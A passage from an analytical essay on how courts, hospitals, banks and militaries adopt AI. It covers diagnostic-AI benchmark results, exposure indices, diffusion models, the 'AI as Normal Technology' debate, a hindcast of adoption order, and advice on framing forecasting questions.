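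Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. The defenders were used to their own routines and doubted that the software would help much. Some distrusted the program because it lacked information they had about a case, although it still predicted better than their intuition. Ethical questions about the design also reduced trust. For example, if judges' sentences depend on race, a program might predict them better by using race, which many defenders would find objectionable.

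The experiment is good evidence that accuracy isn't enough to make professionals use a tool. It doesn't show that the defenders were wrong not to use it, because nobody established that a better prediction would have led to a better sentence. If the benefit was close to zero, a busy lawyer was right to save the time.

Defenders may also count a client's loss as their own. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), an angry post on the blog Simple Justice, attacked David Abrams's earlier request that public defenders try out a tool. It argued that defenders had no right to volunteer their clients for an experiment that might fail. A lawyer who takes this view has an s near 1 even if no client would ever sue. But the same duty to clients should count against relying on intuition that has tested worse.

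Pennsylvania's judges, too, overwhelmingly ignored a risk score designed for sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that individual judges' distrust doesn't explain this, and argues that such tools use a lot of resources without having shown benefits in practice. The Pennsylvania case is therefore a weaker example of institutions being slow to adopt a tool that has shown good results.

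Judges may even protect some defendants by ignoring a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if Virginia's judges had fully followed the state's sentencing algorithm, the largest change would have been a relative rise in imprisonment among defendants under 23. Young people do reoffend more often, but a judge can reasonably treat youth as a reason for leniency, even when the prediction of reoffending is more accurate.

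### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medicine seems to be a clearer case of lag. In October 2026 *Science* published results for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates language models to diagnose patients. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

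The test is more realistic than a written exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which medical tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the details of the case and reveals them gradually. The researchers also estimate what the medical tests would cost. In the 2026 results, a version of the system designed to save money still scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

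But it is still a simulation. Real patients forget symptoms and misunderstand questions, as they did in the British experiment with medical chatbots. The doctors also worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor with such a difficult case could consult specialists. Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so access to colleagues might have raised it further. The study also didn't measure whether patients would get better treatment or live longer.

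In another *Science* study, which came closer to real practice, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on tasks that included actual emergency cases. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model used only text, without the images, sounds and gestures a doctor would notice. David Reich, a senior doctor at Mount Sinai in New York who wasn't involved, called the technology "possibly ready for prime time" in The Public's Radio's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends treating such models as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

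Microsoft plans a study of that kind at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. Nobody has yet tested how reliably the system diagnoses patients by itself, so a hospital that won't allow this isn't ignoring evidence. The case for using such systems as a second opinion is much stronger, because the doctor still decides and a missed diagnosis can be fatal. But doctors would have to judge well when to follow the advice.

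### What hospitals refuse to use

*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) describes which uses of AI hospital technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham in Boston, Reid Health in Indiana and elsewhere still rule out. Health systems have also never switched on a connection between patients' medical records and ChatGPT, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*.

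Many hospital leaders are wary of AI that works without a person. In a survey described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 62.5% of health system leaders named misread data as the top risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% said they relied on people to validate its output. Only 12.5% said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value so far. These figures are all multiples of one eighth, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents.

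The cost-share rule helps explain why the same hospitals adopted scribes so readily. A scribe saves the doctor time every day, and any harm from an error in the notes may come much later and be hard to trace. With autonomous diagnosis, the patient gets much of the benefit of a correct answer, but the hospital can expect a lawsuit over a wrong one. Hospitals may therefore be too relaxed about scribes and too cautious about diagnosis. Scribes are also less dangerous on average, so some difference in caution would make sense even if hospitals bore all the losses from errors.

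### Interviews across professions

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States about why professionals in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector use or avoid AI that their organisations have made available. The reasons fell into four groups: the professional's background, their opinion of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as employers and patients.

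Interviewees said that journalists, lawyers and public officials used software to search and organise large numbers of documents, but that doctors seldom used it to go through patients' histories. This difference was partly due to how easily people could check the output. A public-health worker pointed out that a wrong spreadsheet formula is obvious because it doesn't work. Doctors were less sure that the software was safe or added anything.

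Liability also mattered. One interviewee said that a doctor with expensive malpractice insurance wouldn't want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". Yu and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the research stage of journalism or public-sector work might bring only a mild reprimand. Journalists and public-sector workers both used the software, which fits the cost-share rule.

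Lawyers fit the rule less neatly. They can face serious legal trouble if the software misses a document, and a client will still hold the lawyer responsible even if the supplier has promised to compensate the firm. Yet they use the software, apparently because it saves so many hours that firms can take more clients and charge each one less. This is consistent with the rule, since a large benefit can outweigh a large share of the loss. But unless someone measures the benefit separately, the rule could fit almost any decision after the fact.

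The interviews are better for finding possible reasons than for ranking them. Only two of the 16 interviewees came from law, and none came from finance or the military. Five were mainly researchers rather than practitioners.

The people who buy AI can also be less affected by its errors than the people who use it. A hospital executive may get credit for buying a system whose false alarms nurses have to handle. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, reports that senior doctors and nurses at large health systems think AI investment is outpacing strategic discipline.

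### Does measured reliability drive adoption?

Some institutions adopt AI based on its measured reliability, but other factors often matter more. Banks compare a new credit model with the old one before switching. Mass General Brigham monitors how AI tools perform in real use before extending them to its whole system, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*. But many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model after it performed poorly in tests, and public defenders ignored a predictor that had tested well.

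Hospitals also drop tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes tools that patients ignored or that new Epic features made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown meant to deal with falls. Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid Health's technology chief, said in *AI regrets?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that his organisation had pursued interesting ideas before defining the problem it wanted to solve.

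Financial pressure also affects which AI tools hospitals buy. In *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI* (Bruce, 2026), hospital leaders say that AI purchases now face a much higher bar because of cuts due in 2027 to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. This could lead to more testing, because a hospital with less money wants proof that a tool works. But it could equally favour tools that bring in revenue, whether or not patients benefit.

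Buyers also can't respond to test results they don't understand. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, warns that hospital leaders may not know which AI tools suit their institution or how to evaluate them.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of reliability, because accurate tools may also be cheaper, easier to use or better advertised. Researchers could test the effect more cleanly by giving independent test results for one product to a random half of the hospitals considering it, then comparing how many in each half bought it. Under the cost-share rule, the results should matter most to hospitals that expect to pay for errors. A hospital that gains at any error rate below 5% would gain whether the true rate is 3% or 0.2%, but one whose limit is 0.5% would gain only at 0.2%.

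Making institutions liable for more of their AI's errors should therefore lead to more testing, but could also make them refuse good tools. If a hospital is liable for a cancer that its AI missed but not for one that better AI would have caught, its safest choice may be to leave the AI off.

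## Can the order of adoption be forecast?

Institutions' own plans predict adoption fairly well a year or two ahead. Over longer periods, nobody has shown that they can forecast which domain will use AI first, and the leading theories disagree. Scores of what AI can technically do are a good guide to which workers use chatbots, but a poor one to which institutions let AI influence decisions about life and liberty. For those decisions, who suffers from the errors seems to matter more than technical capability.

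### How exposure indices work

An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI could technically do. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an influential one in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). They took ten uses of AI, such as recognising images and translating languages, and asked people recruited online how closely each related to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. They added up the answers to score each ability. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, records how important each ability is in a job and how much of it the job requires. An occupation's exposure is the average of its ability scores, weighted by importance and required level.

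Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks instead of abilities in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They called a task directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They called it indirectly exposed if the model would need extra software built around it to do this.

Suppose a court clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are indirectly exposed and three are not exposed. The clerk's score is 30% if only direct exposure counts, 70% if both kinds count in full, and 50% if indirect exposure gets half credit, which is a common compromise.

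*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses seven language models to rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The biggest difference between its index and the leading 2023 index came from how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet, not from disagreement about what AI can do. No data can settle the right weight, but forecasters have to choose one, because an institution often can't use a model until someone has connected it to the institution's records.

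### Checks against actual use

Exposure predicts which workers use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. It found that 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures from under 3% to about 25%. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it. The link was stronger among people who had degrees, did abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run.

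Part of the link between exposure and AI use may have little to do with AI, because an exposure index partly measures who works at a computer. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which included a survey of 5,762 workers, the estimated effect of exposure on AI use fell by a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, after allowing for whether people used other workplace technologies.

An index can also go out of date. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares exposure scores with reported use of generative AI in 141 occupations. Reported use ranged from 5% to 87%. Exposure to the machine learning that existed before generative AI did not explain who used the new tools, so a score based on it would have been little help in 2022 for predicting who would start using ChatGPT.

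Official business surveys show a similar pattern across industries. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 49% of information and communication firms used AI in 2024, compared with about 6% of construction firms. But these surveys cover only businesses, so they can't be used to test a forecast about courts or armies.

The data Anthropic publishes on the tasks people use Claude for is more detailed than a survey but covers only Claude's customers. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical jobs account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

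This skew can change results. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found that Eloundou's task scores predicted official employment projections when combined with Claude usage, but not on their own. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the usage data to match the American workforce, the association shrank by 45%. The skew also matters for *Who Counts as Exposed?*, whose ratings matched Claude usage better than the 2023 index did. This may be partly because the new ratings describe Claude's customers well, although they also better matched a separate classification of physical tasks.

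All of these studies except the business surveys measure use by workers. A doctor can start using a chatbot right away, but a hospital has to consider contracts, lawsuits and its existing software, which exposure scores don't measure.

### Rogers's five attributes

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that five attributes affect how fast an innovation spreads. People adopt it sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their habits and values, is simple to use, is easy to try out and produces results that others can see.

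An AI scribe does well on all five. It saves doctors time, fits into an ordinary appointment and takes little training. A doctor can try it for a week, and colleagues can see the finished notes. AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor does much worse. It conflicts with how doctors see their job, and a hospital can't easily try it on a few patients without risk.

Rogers's theory therefore fits what hospitals have done, but it doesn't require the innovation to be reliable. Adoption depends on how the product looks to the person deciding, so a tool will spread quickly if its benefits are obvious and its errors are hard to see, as they are in a doctor's notes.

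Rogers reported that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. That overstates their value for forecasting. A forecaster has to score a product before people adopt it, but most of the studies measured the attributes afterward, when a popular product is bound to look better than what it replaced.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a mathematical model of diffusion in 1969. If F is the share of eventual adopters who already use a product, the adoption rate among the rest is

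p + qF.

The number p represents influences from outside the group, such as advertising or an order from a minister, and q represents the influence of existing users. In past studies, mostly of consumer goods, p averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With those values, 3% of non-users adopt in a year when nobody has the product yet, and 22% adopt when half already have it.

At first, q has almost no effect. If p is 0.02 and 2% of hospitals use a tool, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 raises that year's adoption rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%. A survey of 1,000 hospitals is too small to detect that difference, even though q largely determines how fast the tool spreads later.

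Forecasters also don't know how many institutions will ever adopt. Suppose every hospital will eventually use a note-taking tool, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, but only 30% will ever use a diagnostic tool, with p at 0.067 and q at 0.47 among those hospitals. In a calculation with yearly steps, 8.5% of all hospitals use the note-taking tool after three years and 8.3% use the diagnostic tool, so the early data would look nearly the same. After ten years, the figures are 69% and 29%. Estimates of p and q usually stabilize only after growth has peaked, when a forecast is much less useful.

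Forecasters often borrow p and q from an older technology, but to do so they have to decide which technology AI resembles. The basic model also assumes that the product stays the same and that p is constant. Both assumptions fail when a records supplier switches on an AI feature for hundreds of hospitals, or when a defence secretary orders units to use new models within 30 days.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

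Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will spread slowly wherever errors can do serious harm. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 cases in which decisions about people were based on software's predictions of their behaviour, such as whether they would commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the software relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked inputs. The two conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind innovation. They think safety is a major reason, because a complex model is hard to test in every situation where it might be used, and they add that regulators such as the FDA often enforce caution.

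This is good evidence that institutions were slow to adopt complex methods, but much weaker evidence that they were slow to let software influence important decisions, since they had adopted simple software widely and often without local tests. The essay's example of a complex model that failed, Epic's sepsis tool, was a simple logistic regression that hundreds of hospitals used before outsiders tested it.

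In 2025, before the war with Iran, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their theory because of its classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". Sullivan later attributed these dynamics to rivalry, externalised costs and secrecy. Because the exclusion predates the war, it was not an excuse for a failed prediction. But it means their theory makes no prediction about military AI, the domain where errors kill the most people.

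Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, agrees that institutions have mostly used language models where less is at stake, because nobody can guarantee how the models will perform. Carchidi adds that the organisations adopting the models have had to do much of the work of making them usable, by rearranging their operations around limitations they poorly understand. This could also support a forecast of fast adoption, since an institution willing to rearrange its operations doesn't need to wait for a reliable model.

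### Objections and later versions

Critics dispute the essay's comparison with the personal computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The survey behind the comparison also leaves out AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest users. Both points are reasonable and show how much a forecast depends on the technology chosen for comparison.

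The reply also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. This is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but it also implies that predicting when an institution such as a court will use AI mainly requires knowing about the institution.

*Lab vs. Life*, a more sympathetic commentary, suggests that companies or countries willing to take risks could out-compete cautious ones, which resembles the Pentagon's argument for speed. That could happen in banking but is much less likely in courts, because a defendant can't move the case to a faster judge.

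In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of rapid adoption by arguing that many people who have access to AI hardly use it, or use it only for minor tasks. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. One survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The share of doctors using any AI has risen a lot since then, but that share doesn't show how much of the rise is in diagnosis.

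Their position has changed little since. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, defends the theory unless there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written in November, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of social change will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by capabilities.

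Narayanan made a sharper claim in the July talk, that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and being automated. British financial firms fit this well, since very few have given agents broad autonomy. Maven formally fits it, because a person approves each strike. But if officers approve targets too quickly to check them, the system is close to having all three properties. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that a person who has to approve every AI decision may become a rubber stamp.

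The wider prediction of change over "decades" is hard to test until those decades have passed. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because it depends on choices people have not yet made. This may be wise, but their theory therefore rules out very little in the next few years.

### A hindcast from the end of 2022

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on events that have already happened, using only what was known beforehand. The end of 2022 is a good starting point because ChatGPT had just appeared. A hindcast from that date could use Felten's index but not Eloundou's, which did not exist yet.

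A forecaster could have ranked the four domains by technical exposure or by tested reliability. Finance and law rank high on technical exposure in Felten's index, and hospitals would rank lower because they do more physical work. Putting militaries last would be a guess, since O*NET has no ability ratings for specifically military jobs. Finance would also rank first on tested reliability, because banks had compared their models' predictions with outcomes for years. Hospitals would come next, with tests of image-reading software, then courts, whose risk scores were wrong about a third of the time, and then militaries, which had published almost nothing.

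A forecaster who goes by regulation would expect the most loosely regulated domain to adopt first. Banks had detailed guidance on checking models, and the FDA reviewed some hospital software. Courts had few rules beyond occasional warnings, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons did not cover software that only advises. A forecaster who goes by who bears the harm would expect adoption to come first in the domain whose institutions bear the smallest share of the harm from their own errors.

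The order depends on what counts as adoption. If any use of AI counts, the rough order in recent years is finance, hospitals, militaries, courts. The order changes if adoption means letting generative AI inform the most serious decisions. Militaries then come first, because Maven's language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Hospitals are second, since AI now drafts notes that later doctors rely on. Courts are third, since only a minority of federal judges use AI regularly. Finance is last, because few firms let generative AI move money or make decisions about customers.

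Four domains form six pairs, so each ranking can be scored by how many pairs it put in the right order.

| Basis of the ranking | Predicted order | Pairs right, any use of AI | Pairs right, gravest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exposure | Finance, courts, hospitals, militaries | 4 | 0 |
| Tested reliability | Finance, hospitals, courts, militaries | 5 | 1 |
| Looseness of regulation | Militaries, courts, hospitals, finance | 1 | 5 |
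| Small share of error costs | Militaries, courts, hospitals, finance | 1 | 5 |

Tested reliability comes closest to predicting which of the four domains use AI at all, but it ranks them almost backwards for AI use in the gravest decisions. Regulation and the consequences of error come closest to predicting use in those decisions, but rank the domains almost backwards for any use at all. Because these two factors rank the domains identically, comparing the domains can't show which one matters, or whether both result from something else, such as political power.

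This is weak evidence, because a theory could easily fit by chance. Four domains have 24 possible orders, so a random guess is exactly right one time in 24 and puts at least five of the six pairs in the right order one time in six. The table contains three different rankings, and a random outcome would agree with at least one of them on five or more pairs in 10 of the 24 cases.

The actual order of adoption is also debatable. If the points tables that courts use for bail count as AI, courts could move up to second place for any use, and the forecast based on technical exposure would then be exactly right. Finance's first place was also easy to predict, because Britain's regulators had reported in October 2022 that 72% of the financial firms they surveyed were already using or developing machine learning. A theory should at least predict the order better than simply assuming that the current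 leader will stay ahead.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who makes these rankings in 2026 knows how things turned out. In a fairer test, people who don't know the later figures would rank the domains from the 2022 evidence, with the names removed.

### Ranking tasks instead of domains

Comparing tasks within a domain would give more data and avoid some of the differences between surveys. In Richwine and colleagues' figures for 2025, more American hospitals used AI scribes than used AI to interpret images, write messages to patients or run a patient chatbot. At the end of 2022, image-reading software had by far the best test results of the four, so a forecast based on tested reliability would have wrongly put it first. Rogers's attributes and the cost-share rule both point to scribes, the latter because a hospital seldom pays for an error in its notes.

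Eloundou's index can be used to forecast the order of adoption because it scores each task, but an occupational index like Felten's can't, because it gives a doctor one score for the whole job.

With four tasks from each of the four domains, a forecaster would have 16 items to rank. A rank correlation above about 0.5 between the forecast and actual orders would arise by chance only about one time in 40. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks in the same hospital share a budget, a regulator and often a supplier, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker.

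### How past forecasts fared

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Narayanan notes that radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and has increased its radiology staff by 55%. A forecast that hospitals would use AI to read scans would have been right, but Hinton also assumed that using AI for a task removes the need for the person who did it.

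Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader set of predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were mostly wrong, even in direction, and they report that Kokotajlo accepted this. They disagree with Kokotajlo about AI in general, so their praise is stronger evidence than their criticism, though it concerns only one forecaster's record.

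Forecasting platforms have produced little evidence on institutions. Their questions need clear answers, which favours questions about test scores. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but a correct answer would not show whether any court or hospital had changed how it works. Resolved questions about a named kind of institution using AI for a named task seem to be very rare. Expert surveys have begun to cover use, but mostly across the whole economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, has forecast the share of American working hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, a forecast nobody can check yet.

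Institutions' own plans have a better record, though a short one:

- In the 2024 survey of British financial firms, 75% used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. By 2026 the share was 86%, about what the plans implied and a year early, although the sample had changed.
- In 2024, 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI built into their health records, and about a quarter planned to within a year. That implied roughly 56%, and the figure for 2025 was 61%.
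- In early 2024, American businesses' answers to a Census Bureau survey implied that 6.6% would use AI by the autumn. The actual share was about 6%.

These forecasts were all accurate to within about five points. An institution that plans to adopt AI has often chosen a supplier and set aside money, so its answer reflects information that no outside theory includes. But all three surveys covered AI use in general, so they can't show whether institutions could predict equally well when they will let AI act without a person. They also don't cover militaries, which don't publish such plans in comparable form.

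### Which predictors to use

A forecaster predicting AI use over the next year or two should start with current adoption and stated plans, then adjust for anything that could affect many institutions' decisions at once. A big supplier's release schedule may matter more than hundreds of separate decisions. A recent task-based exposure index helps predict use by individual workers, especially alongside data on education and computer use.

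For consequential uses, forecasters could ask who would suffer from errors, who would be blamed and whether a rival is pushing the institution to adopt quickly. The hindcast only slightly supports this approach, but the reasoning is plausible and the other predictors did badly. Tested reliability may still help predict which systems institutions will allow to work without review. Banks let well-tested fraud models block payments automatically, but are reluctant to let language models make payments.

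A forecast of adoption should also depend on surveys or administrative records rather than benchmark scores. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, matches a measure to each stage, with benchmarks for the development of new methods, trials with real users for products, and surveys for early adoption.

A good forecasting question about adoption specifies the institutions, the task, the degree of human review, the threshold, the date and the source of the answer. An example is "In the American Hospital Association's 2027 survey, will at least 20% of responding hospitals report that AI sends patients medical advice that no member of staff has reviewed?" The association would have to add an item to its survey, and the question should become void if it didn't. "Will hospitals adopt AI chatbots by 2028?" is a poor question because a hospital whose chatbot books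 appointments could count as a yes.

The forecaster should also record how many hospitals already send patients unreviewed chatbot replies and what share of messages these cover, since otherwise a hospital that sends one a month would count the same as one that sends thousands a day. A Second question could be how many of those hospitals tested the chatbot on their own patients' messages before switching it on. Together, the answers would show how fast hospitals were adopting chatbots and whether they were doing so before they had evidence that the chatbots were reliable.
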